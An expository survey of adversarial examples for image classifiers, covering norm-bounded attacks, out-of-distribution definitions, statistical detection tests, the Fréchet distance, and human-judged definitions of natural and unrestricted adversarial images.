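# Whether Adversarial Images from Outside the Training Distribution Can Look Natural to People

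## How image classifiers are fooled, and why people serve as the judge

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong because somebody chose or made it for that purpose. In image recognition, the best-known kind, and the subject of most research, is a photograph with a change so faint that people can hardly see it. An attacker can also edit a picture heavily or compose a new one, and the result may have little in common with the images the model learned from. Whether such an image can still look natural to a person depends partly on how these models learn and partly on who decides what an image shows.

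### What a classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, represented as a row of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs used throughout this research, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is 3,072 numbers. Its ten labels include cat, dog, ship and truck. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write a classifier as a function $f$ that maps $m$ pixel values to one of $k$ labels. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of adjustable weights, compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score.

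Engineers train the network on images with known labels, called the training set, rather than writing rules for what a cat looks like. An algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until the network's answers on those images mostly match the labels. The engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of images not used in training.

A good test score predicts how well the network will do on further images only under an assumption. Goodfellow states it in *A Research Agenda* (2019) as the requirement that every training and test image be drawn independently from the same probability distribution, which he calls $p_{\text{data}}$. The training and test sets are then like two handfuls of photographs from one enormous bag. They are statistically alike, so what worked on one tends to work on the other. Classifiers do extremely well under this assumption. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets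 99.5% of test images right, according to leaderboard figures that Bunzel collected in *VanillaBench* (2026).

An attacker who supplies the test images has no reason to draw them from the training distribution, $p_{\text{data}}$. They follow a new distribution, $p_{\text{adv}}$ in Goodfellow's notation. In most published attacks, $p_{\text{adv}}$ stays close to $p_{\text{data}}$ because the attacker starts with an ordinary image and changes it only slightly.

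### Norm-bounded adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues showed that a very small change to an image can make a deep network misclassify it. They took an image $x$ that the network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make $f(x+r)=l$ while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. The exact minimum is too hard to compute in general, so they approximated it. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

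They also tested random noise on handwritten digits. A network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when the noise was strong enough to make them hardly readable. Changes designed to fool the network, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, reduced its accuracy to 0%. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain this with arithmetic. Much of a network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding the products. Suppose an attacker changes every input by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $w$, the sum grows by $\varepsilon w n$. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, that is about $96w$, even though no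 single pixel has changed much. Moving 96 inputs of average weight across their whole range would have the same effect. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea to a whole network. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves the value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. A stronger version, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

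The usual definition has two conditions. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a change $\delta$ produces a norm-bounded adversarial example if

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon.$$

The first condition requires the classifier to give a wrong answer. The second limits the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, which is the largest change to any single value. Researchers also use other norms, such as one that measures straight-line distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for resistance to attacks, sets the limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Colour values in an image file run from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values can change at once.

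Ordinary networks have no resistance to such attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a standard network had 94.78% accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack at the 8/255 limit. The main defence is adversarial training, which mixes attacked images into the training data. Mądry and colleagues used it to reach 46% accuracy under attack in 2017. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on untouched images. The scores under attack are upper bounds, because a network counts as robust on an image if the available attacks fail to find a harmful change, and a better attack might find one.

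### How the bound replaces a judge

The label $y$ in the formula was given by a person to the original image. An algorithm then alters the image and the old label carries over, without anyone checking that it still fits. Goodfellow and colleagues write that in adversarial training a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" takes the place of a human one. Researchers trust the copied label because the bound on the perturbation is small. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small perturbation cannot change the category of the object in an image, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, name the same assumption as the motivation for the standard definition. This assumption allows a computer to attack ten thousand test images, score the results and publish a ranking without a person seeing any of them.

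The definition still depends on human judgment. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes the permitted region around an image as the one where a human observer would classify every image in the same way. A limit on the norm of the change is a guess at where that region ends. Goodfellow and colleagues had a good argument for very small limits. An 8-bit image file discards all differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to them. But a limit of 8/255 is eight times larger, and whether people still classify the altered image as before has to be tested.

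Attacked images mostly still fit their original labels in people's eyes, but there are exceptions. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran the standard attack at 8/255 against their best CIFAR-10 model, which got 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to name what those 2,629 images showed. The team kept an image as valid if two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. That left 727 images that no longer fitted their label. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would have read all the remaining images correctly, human accuracy on the full attacked set comes to about 90%. The panel was very small and came from the team's own laboratory,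 and attacks on unusually robust networks seem to produce changes that confuse people more than attacks on ordinary networks do. Still, on a benchmark that treats all 10,000 original labels as correct, these people would also fall short of a perfect score.

The assumption that changes within the limit leave the correct answer the same can fail when the limit is larger. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn one digit into another. One of these networks came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change within the limit could alter its correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues made altered digits within the limit and asked people to label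 them. On the digits altered by hand, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time, because it kept giving the original answer, which counts as robust under the formula, even after the digit had become a different one.

The bound also excludes changes that people would barely notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is, for most images, a large change by any of these norms. Tramèr and colleagues proved that replacing the norm with a distance that always agrees with human judgement, so that images with the same label lie closer together than images with different ones, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Anyone who had such a distance could label every new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

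### When the bound goes

If the attacker may change an image by any amount, the first condition of the formula no longer makes sense on its own. An attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat and claim success when the network classified the new image as a cat. An image made from scratch has no original whose label could carry over.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore change the broad definition of an adversarial example to an image $x^*$, made by an attacker, for which $f(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x^*)$. The oracle $\mathcal{O}$ is an idealised judge that returns the true label of any image, or a "garbage" label if the image has none. In practice, the oracle is a panel of people. For their digits, Tramèr and colleagues counted the label as changed only when more than 70% of the panel gave the same new answer.

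The broad definition seems to fit real attackers better than the narrow one. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service whose attacker would need an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or a re-filmed television screen as long as they can follow the fight. When a banned visitor wears a disguise to get past a face-recognition camera, a guard is watching too, so the disguise has to pass for a real face.

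*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. The title is the usual name for attack images that can differ by any amount from an existing picture. Attackers could submit any image, and an attack succeeded only if every human judge agreed that the image was unambiguously, say, a bird and the model confidently answered "bicycle". Models could decline to answer on strange inputs, but they had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. Because people had to examine each submission, the organisers planned to accept no more than ten a day from any team.

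Under such rules, success depends partly on what people see. A picture of coloured static cannot win, however confidently the model labels it a bicycle, because the judges will not call it a bird, so there is no correct label for the model to get wrong. But the judges only have to agree unanimously that the image plainly shows a bird, and a child's drawing might pass that test without anyone mistaking it for a photograph.

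Adversarial images from outside the training distribution raise two questions. The first is whether an image can be out-of-distribution and still look natural to people. An image is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training images or would be very improbable among them. The answer depends partly on covariate shift, a change in which images occur while the correct label of each stays the same. The second question is how often images made to fool models have both properties. Answering it requires having people judge the images and counting the results. A defence that covers only small changes can miss other kinds of readable images, such as one that has been rotated slightly. When nobody can read an image, a model's wrong answer does not show that it has failed at a task people can do.

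## What it means for adversarial images to follow a different distribution

Researchers who call adversarial images out-of-distribution may mean any of four things. The first is that the images, as a set, have different statistics from the training set. The second is that a particular image would appear only very rarely in the training distribution, and the third is that it could never appear there. The fourth is that the image shows a class of thing absent from training, such as a zebra given to a classifier with no label for zebras. An image can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the rest, and only some of them give any reason to expect that people will find it odd.

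### Four claims under one phrase

A probability distribution over images specifies how often each possible image comes up. Strictly speaking, "this image follows a different distribution" describes the process that produced the image, or the set it came in, because a single image cannot follow a distribution. Similarly, a single roll of six may come from a fair die or a loaded one, and it takes many rolls to tell which.

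A single image has a probability under the training distribution, but that number is awkward to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. Almost any particular photograph is extremely improbable, however ordinary it looks. "Improbable" therefore has to mean improbable compared with other images, and someone has to choose the cut-off. Researchers also don't know the true distribution and must estimate it from a finite sample.

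A distribution's support is roughly the set of all images with a probability above zero, so an image that the distribution could never produce lies outside its support. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that recognise their own uncertainty, mentions inputs outside the support but uses a looser definition of out-of-distribution inputs as those that differ significantly from the training data. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether only new classes count, or changes of style and context too. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) points out that perfect detection is impossible in general if the two distributions have some images in common. It is also hard to show that an image lies outside the support of photographs, because camera noise could in principle produce almost any array of pixels. The theory that real images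 lie in a thin region of pixel space, called the data manifold, is an attempt to draw a more useful boundary.

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recommends that for most machine-learning tasks "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels. An image is then out-of-distribution if it shows none of the classes in the training data. Under this definition, any picture of a cat, however strange, is in-distribution for a classifier that has learned cats. A picture of a zebra is out-of-distribution for a classifier with no zebra label, but it makes a poor adversarial example because every label the classifier could return is wrong.

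### Covariate shift and new classes

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use formulas to separate a change in the images from a change in the classes. Write $p(x)$ for how often an image $x$ occurs and $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that its correct label is $y$. Under covariate shift,

$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{new}}(x) \quad\text{but}\quad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x).$$

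Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, but the probability of each label given an image stays the same. A classifier trained on daytime photographs faces covariate shift when it is used at night, because a cat in the dark is still a cat. An attacker who edits a photograph of a cat so that people still see a cat also causes covariate shift. When new classes appear, the probability of each label given an image changes as well.

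Researchers often call a set of new-class images "near" or "far" according to how hard it is to tell from the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the usual near set is CIFAR-100, which has similar small photographs of other things, and the usual far set is SVHN, which consists of house numbers. Mukhoti and colleagues object that nobody had defined nearness independently of a particular model. Their own scheme asks whether images look like the training images and whether they show the same classes:

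| | Shows a training class | Shows a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the training images | In-distribution | Near out-of-distribution |
| Looks different from them | Shifted | Far out-of-distribution |

A norm-bounded adversarial example belongs in the top left corner. It looks almost exactly like a training image and shows the same thing, so it is in-distribution under this scheme. Other researchers call the same image out-of-distribution because attacked images have unusual statistics as a group. Both descriptions can be right, since the first is about how a single image looks and what it shows, while the second is about the statistics of many attacked images.

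The "shifted" corner is the most interesting here because people can still name what such images show. An image can also look different from the training images and still look natural. A training set might contain no snow-covered streets, but most people would still find a photograph of one ordinary. Mukhoti and colleagues sorted their images without human judges. They used a neural network's features to measure resemblance to the training images, and disagreement among several classifiers to estimate whether an image showed a training class.

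### Selecting errors changes the distribution

Nobody has to alter an image to change the distribution. Suppose that 95% of cat photographs show the cat in an ordinary pose and 5% show it upside down. A classifier gets 2% of the ordinary photographs wrong and 60% of the upside-down ones. As shares of all the photographs, its errors are

$$0.95\times 0.02 = 0.019 \ \text{(ordinary)}, \qquad 0.05\times 0.60 = 0.030 \ \text{(upside down)}.$$

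In total, the classifier misclassifies 4.9% of the photographs. Upside-down photographs make up $0.030/0.049$, or about 61%, of these errors, compared with 5% of the original data.

The same calculation works for any kind of image. If $e(x)$ is the classifier's error rate on images of kind $x$ and $\bar{e}$ is its overall error rate, then

$$p(x\mid \text{error}) = p(x)\,\frac{e(x)}{\bar{e}}.$$

Upside-down cats become about twelve times as common ($0.60/0.049$), and ordinary poses fall to about 0.4 times their old frequency. The statistics of the set have changed a great deal, but the other three claims are false. Every picture came from the original distribution, so none is impossible under it. All of them show cats, and even the rarer pose appears in about one in twenty of the original photographs, so it is not improbable. ImageNet-A, a well-known collection of unmodified photographs that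 classifiers get wrong, relies on this kind of selection.

The example also shows that an unusual image is not necessarily a misclassified one. The classifier gets 40% of the upside-down cats right, and 39% of its errors are cats in ordinary poses. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) makes the general point that whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the task and the training data, not on the classifier. A perfect detector of unusual images would therefore still miss many errors and reject many images that the classifier handles well.

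One photograph gives only limited evidence about which collection it came from. In an equal mix of the original data and the errors, a photograph of an upside-down cat has a 92% chance of coming from the errors, but an ordinary one still has a 29% chance. Ten photographs from the same collection give much stronger evidence. A rule that flags a batch when at least three of the ten are upside down would catch about 99% of batches of errors and wrongly flag about 1% of batches of original data.

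### Goodfellow's account of attacks

In Goodfellow's account, most attacks break only one part of the usual assumption about test images: the images are still independent of one another but no longer come from the training distribution. The attacker draws an image and its label from the ordinary distribution, then looks for the most damaging permitted change:

$$x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}, \qquad \tilde{x}=x+\arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\leq\varepsilon} L(x+\eta,\,y).$$

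Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on the image. Running the procedure repeatedly produces samples from the attack distribution $p_{\text{adv}}$, so the procedure defines $p_{\text{adv}}$ implicitly, without a formula for the probability of a given attack image.

The starting photographs in this procedure are still random. Goodfellow points out that an attacker may be able to choose them, and can then break the independence assumption without altering any image. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An attacker who submits ordinary test images needs 50 tries on average to find a mistake, and can then keep submitting that image. Over 10,000 submissions, the error rate comes to more than 99%. The repeated image is an unmodified photograph from the usual source, so defences against small changes do not help. But the full set of submissions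 is very different from a random sample, which would hardly ever contain one photograph thousands of times.

### Statistical tests on sets of images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the distribution a classifier has learned, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. This is the selection argument again, and it applies to any collection of mistakes, including the upside-down cats, so it gives no reason to think that the images look strange. Grosse and colleagues also tested whether a modest sample is enough to reveal the difference.

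They used a kernel two-sample test. A kernel $k$ is a formula that gives a high number for similar images and a low one for dissimilar images. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

The images $x$ and $x'$ come from the ordinary data, and $y$ and $y'$ from the suspect set. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel to zero. Samples rarely give exactly zero, so Grosse and colleagues resampled the images 10,000 times to estimate how large a discrepancy chance would produce. They concluded that the distributions differed if the probability of a discrepancy at least as large as the one they observed was below 0.05.

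They repeated each test 200 times and called an attack "confidently detected" only if every repetition found a difference. Legitimate digits from MNIST passed about 95% of the time, as they should at that threshold. The results for attacked digits depended on the attack:

- Ten images were enough for an attack on a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier.
- The fast gradient sign method, at a strong setting of 0.275 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, took 50.
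- An attack that changes only a few pixels, about 20 on average, took 100.
- An attack on decision trees that changes about one pixel escaped even with 500 images, although one version of the test that compared digits class by class caught it with 50.

The statistic also rises after harmless changes. Mirrored digits had a discrepancy of 0.306 from the training data, compared with 0.105 for unaltered test digits and 0.281 for digits altered by a weaker gradient attack.

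The method did not carry over easily to colour photographs. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that the test usually failed to separate attacked from ordinary images on CIFAR-10. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure and traced much of it to the kernel, which compared raw pixels in a fixed way and needed far too many images to find the difference. The test detected the attacks when they instead compared features, the numbers that a trained network computes in its second-to-last layer. They also corrected the test for cases where an attacker makes several images from one photograph. Such images are not independent, which can cause the ordinary test to raise false alarms.

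Newer tests need very few images. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely a set's features spread and how much they move when random noise is added to each image. With only ten CIFAR-10 images, all attacked at a limit of 4/255, it detected a difference essentially every time, compared with 29% of the time for the test by Gao and colleagues. Mixing in ordinary images makes detection much harder. When one image in a hundred was adversarial, *USAD* flagged even a batch of 1,000 only 6.7% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

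Zhou and colleagues state that such a test checks whether two distributions are equal, and that an attack is just one way they can differ. The two parts of their test flagged about 8% and 10% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of ordinary photographs with the same ten classes, although nobody had attacked these images. The attacked batches were much further from the training data, and a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches still caught more than 99% of the attacked batches.

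### An attack that matches natural features

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, built an attack to evade these tests. Their "statistical indistinguishability attack" alters a batch of photographs together. It aims to make the network give each image a chosen wrong label, and to match the batch's features to those of natural photographs that the network gives the same labels. It changes no pixel value by more than 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale.

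When the attack matched features only at the network's fifth layer, a test at that layer detected 3% of the batches, but a test at the fourteenth layer detected all of them. Kaya and colleagues then targeted every layer together. On a CIFAR-10 network, 97% of the resulting images received the intended wrong label, and tests on batches of 100 images detected between 0% and 3% of the batches, depending on the layer. The same tests detected standard attacks every time with batches of 50 images.

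An older method changes each attacked image so that its features move closer to those of one natural photograph. The resulting images can pass detectors that check images one at a time, but the set-level tests still detected more than 60% of the batches at most of the network's layers. A set of images can be abnormal even if each image passes on its own, as a set of ten photographs of upside-down cats would be.

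The matched images still differed statistically from natural photographs. When the test by Gao and colleagues was tuned on 1,000 attacked images and run on another 1,000, its detection rate rose to 78%. Images made against one network were also easier to detect in the features of another. Zhou and colleagues found that their newer test still detected attacks designed to evade it 82% of the time with ten images, and essentially always with twenty. Passing a test means only that the test found no difference in particular features with a particular number of images.

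People could reveal the difference by labeling only a few images. The network in the main experiment correctly labels 94% of ordinary test images. If people still see the original objects in the attacked images, they would disagree with the network on nine or ten out of ten attacked images, but usually on at most one out of ten ordinary images. The feature tests miss this difference because they compare attacked images with photographs the network gave the same label, without checking whether that label is right.

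Another experiment by Kaya and colleagues shows that images can match in features but differ in content. They altered pictures of house numbers by at most 0.01, less than three of the 255 brightness steps, to make the pictures' features match those of CIFAR-10 photographs. A leading detector of out-of-distribution images then did no better than chance. A person would presumably still see house numbers, which are not among CIFAR-10's classes.

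### The Fréchet distance

Research on generated images usually reports how far apart two sets are instead of testing whether they differ at all. The standard measure is the Fréchet distance, called FID when the features come from Inception, a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The calculation starts by passing every image in both sets through the network. As *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021) notes, this reduces a typical ImageNet picture from 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 features. For each set, one then computes the average of every feature, written as a list $m$, and a table $C$ of how much the features vary and how they vary together, called the covariance. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, give the formula as

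$$\text{FID}=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on the diagonal of a table.

With a single feature the formula becomes simple: the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Take the cats again, and let the one feature be 1 for an upside-down cat and 0 for any other. The original data have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.218. The errors have an average of 0.612 and a standard deviation of 0.487. The distance is

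$$(0.612-0.05)^2+(0.487-0.218)^2\approx 0.316+0.073=0.39.$$

If the only feature were whether the photograph shows a cat, every image in both sets would score 1, and the distance between the sets would be zero.

The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. According to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Inception's features correspond almost directly to ImageNet's classes and may ignore anything that does not help to tell those classes apart. On a collection of portraits, the features responded more to seat belts and suits than to the faces. The formula also uses only the averages and covariances of the features. It gives the true distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, but *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out that Inception features are not Gaussian. Two sets with quite different features can therefore get a distance of zero.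 *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that even the software used to resize the pictures beforehand can change the score greatly.

Sample size also affects the estimate. Two random samples from the same set of photographs will have slightly different averages and covariances, so the usual estimate is above zero even when the true distance is zero. Chong and Forsyth showed that this error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of generated images, and that its size depends on the source of the images. They trained two image generators of identical design and found that $N$ determined which one scored better, so using the same number of images for both does not make the comparison fair.

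*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, the number of images needed for an accurate estimate grows with the square of the number of features. With 2,048 features, that square is about 4.2 million, while common practice is to use 50,000 images. The paper cites an artificial example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order. In some of its own experiments on image generators, the usual estimate was still noticeably too high at 300,000 images.

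Because the error follows a known pattern, researchers can remove much of it. A simple version of Chong and Forsyth's correction splits $N$ images into groups of $2N/3$ and $N/3$, computes the distance for each group, doubles the result from the larger group and subtracts the result from the smaller one. If the error is $a/n$ for a group of $n$ images, the two errors cancel:

$$2\cdot\frac{3a}{2N}-\frac{3a}{N}=0.$$

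Chen and colleagues developed corrections that remove more of the remaining error, and tested them with features from Inception and two newer networks.

Even a perfectly estimated Fréchet distance scores only the set as a whole, not the individual pictures. Ten unreadable images among 50,000 good photographs would usually change the averages very little. A set containing only upside-down cats could score badly even if every picture were an ordinary photograph.

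## What researchers mean by a natural image

Researchers use "natural" as loosely as "out-of-distribution". For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues gathered photographs from websites such as Flickr and kept clear, unedited ones that fooled a classifier. A neural network generated the images in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017). In *VENOM* (2025), Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao call an adversarial image natural if a generator makes it from random noise, and merely "unrestricted" if the generator starts from an existing picture. They note that some other studies use the two terms interchangeably.

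### Five properties

When researchers call an image natural, they usually mean that it has at least one of these properties:

- It is legible, so people can say what it shows.
- It is label-preserving. People give it the label its maker intended, or the label of the picture the maker started from.
- It is realistic, so people take it for an ordinary photograph.
- It is imperceptibly modified. Somebody has altered it, but people rate it as no more altered than untouched pictures.
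- It occurs in the world without alteration, which means that it is a photograph nobody has edited.

Whether anyone has edited a photograph is a fact about its history. The other properties depend on what people report when they look at the image, so they can vary with the viewer and the question asked.

"Natural" also has a statistical meaning that doesn't depend on observers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, equates it with lying within the manifold of natural inputs. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* aims to stay on that manifold by searching the outputs of a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. The search starts at the code of an existing picture and tries codes further and further away until the classifier's output changes. If the generator has learned the statistics of real images well, all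 its outputs should share them. Under this definition, an image far from the manifold is unnatural even if everyone who sees it takes it for an ordinary photograph.

### How the properties come apart

Almost anyone can recognise a dog in a pencil sketch, but nobody takes the sketch for a photograph. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) gives sketches as an example of images on which a model trained on photographs will probably fail. It explains that people identify objects by shape, while neural networks rely mainly on texture. An image can also keep its label without being realistic. *Latent Magic* (2023) shows an altered cat with a strange paw and no mouth, and argues that people would still recognise it as a cat although no such animal exists.

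*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack that shifts the colours throughout a picture without changing the shapes, which could turn a tree blue. It relies on the finding that people sort objects by shape more than by colour. This seems to work for trees, but a lemon turned green may look like a lime. The picture is then still legible, and perhaps realistic, but its correct label has changed.

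A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar machine part is realistic, although most people could not say what it shows. People do not always choose the official label, even for unedited photographs that researchers have picked for clarity. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of theirs correctly. People also do not always find real photographs realistic. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), 32 people rated pictures of traffic signs from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), and the real signs averaged 4.17, so a standard that required a perfect score would exclude many real photographs.

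An "imperceptible" change can be one that people miss even when they compare the image with its original, or one that they miss when they see only the modified image. If an attacker repaints the wall behind a dog from white to pale green, anyone who sees both versions will notice, but someone who sees only the green wall probably won't suspect a change. Gilmer and colleagues use "indistinguishable" when the image must pass a comparison with the original, and "non-suspicious" when it only has to look like a real input. In the list above, "imperceptibly modified" has the weaker meaning, since people rate each image without seeing its original. An edit can pass that test and still change the correct label, for instance by seamlessly replacing the dog with a cat. An edit to an unrealistic picture can also pass, since a small change to a video game scene may look no more edited than the rest of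 the game.

Attackers need different properties for different purposes. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish "content-preserving" changes, after which a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person, from "content-constrained" inputs, which must show, for example, a cat, though any cat will do. Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass its subject needs viewers to recognise the victim, but can tolerate visible editing. In the loosest situation they describe, the attacker may submit anything and needs none of the five properties. *SoK* (2024) expresses these situations mathematically using a "distinguisher", a function with human-like abilities that returns 0 or 1 for each image.

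### An oracle for realistic images

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, wrote a definition that several later papers build on. Let $f$ be the classifier, $\mathcal{O}$ the human oracle and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of all images that look realistic to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any member of

$$\{x\in\mathcal{R} : f(x)\neq\mathcal{O}(x)\}.$$

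This set includes norm-bounded adversarial examples, provided people still see the original object in them.

The restriction to $\mathcal{R}$ excludes coloured static, for which the oracle has no sensible label. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) drops the restriction and defines the oracle on every allowable image. Its oracle must assign one of the classifier's labels even to static. If the oracle labels the static "bird" and the classifier labels it "bicycle", the static counts as an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their oracle a "garbage" label.

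Taken literally, however, the restriction to realistic images also excludes the sketch and the blue tree, which Song and colleagues probably did not intend. In their motivating example, an attacker makes a stop sign to fool a car. The sign's lettering and size may differ from those of a real sign as long as people recognize it as a stop sign. Song and colleagues argue that every input that fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential threat, and that argument applies to any legible image, realistic or not.

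Song and colleagues' main test also measures legibility more than realism. They generated images from scratch, five paid workers labelled each one, and the majority label counted as correct. Workers could click "N/A" if they thought an image was not legitimate or belonged to no class, but someone looking at a clumsy, readable 7 has little reason to. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority label was right 99.6% of the time. For some experiments, they used another test that comes closer to measuring realism, in which workers saw a generated image next to a real one and had to pick out the generated one.

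### The bird-or-bicycle rules

Brown and colleagues ask for an "unambiguous" bird or bicycle. Their detailed instructions to the judges rule out a child's drawing of a bird, even though such a drawing could be unambiguous. At least three judges say whether each image contains a bird anywhere, including a toy or a painting of one, and then answer the same question about bicycles. The answers range from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", and a judge should give a definite answer only if confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. An image is kept only if every judge is sure that it contains one of the two and not the other.

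The judges then mark the largest bird or bicycle. It must fill at least half of the image and lie entirely within the frame, with nothing in front of it. It must also be a real bird or bicycle, not a drawing, sculpture or toy, although a photorealistic computer rendering is acceptable.

These rules do not match any one of the five properties. They exclude many unedited photographs, such as one of a sparrow half hidden by a leaf, and allow renderings of birds that never existed. They also don't require the picture as a whole to look normal, so a bird with bright purple feathers against a background of static could pass if all the judges accepted it as a real bird.

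The voting rule also affects which images qualify. Suppose 80% of people would call an image a bird. The probability that three randomly chosen judges all say "bird" is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. Under the majority-of-five rule that Song and colleagues use, the same image gets the label "bird" about 94% of the time. Requiring unanimity suits a contest in which a single confident mistake defeats a model, because it leaves the model's owner little room to dispute the right answer. But it also excludes many images that most people can recognize.

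### Definitions based on where an image comes from

In *MagNet*, a defence against adversarial attacks, Meng and Chen (2017) define an adversarial example as an image that does not occur naturally and whose classification differs from the prevailing human judgement. An image "occurs naturally" if the process that supplies images for the task produces it with non-negligible probability.

Meng and Chen leave out mistakes on natural images because they consider them ordinary test errors, which show only that the classifier generalises poorly, and because finding them by brute force would require people to collect and label huge numbers of pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues later made the labour manageable by using labels that website users had already supplied and having classifiers discard the easy pictures, although the project still took graduate students several months.

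Because nobody knows the true probabilities, Meng and Chen treat existing collections such as MNIST and CIFAR as the natural images. Their definition has little to do with appearance, since a photograph with faint adversarial noise looks ordinary but does not count as natural. People may also judge an input unlikely to belong to the task, such as a picture of a tiger given to a classifier of handwritten digits. An adversarial example in this sense may therefore show nothing the classifier has learned to recognise.

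Collins and colleagues, by contrast, call misclassified test images "natural adversarial samples" and regard them as the strongest kind of unconstrained attack, because they contain no alteration for a defence to remove. They also count every misclassified natural image as a constrained adversarial sample, the class that covers norm-bounded examples, because a change of zero is within any limit.

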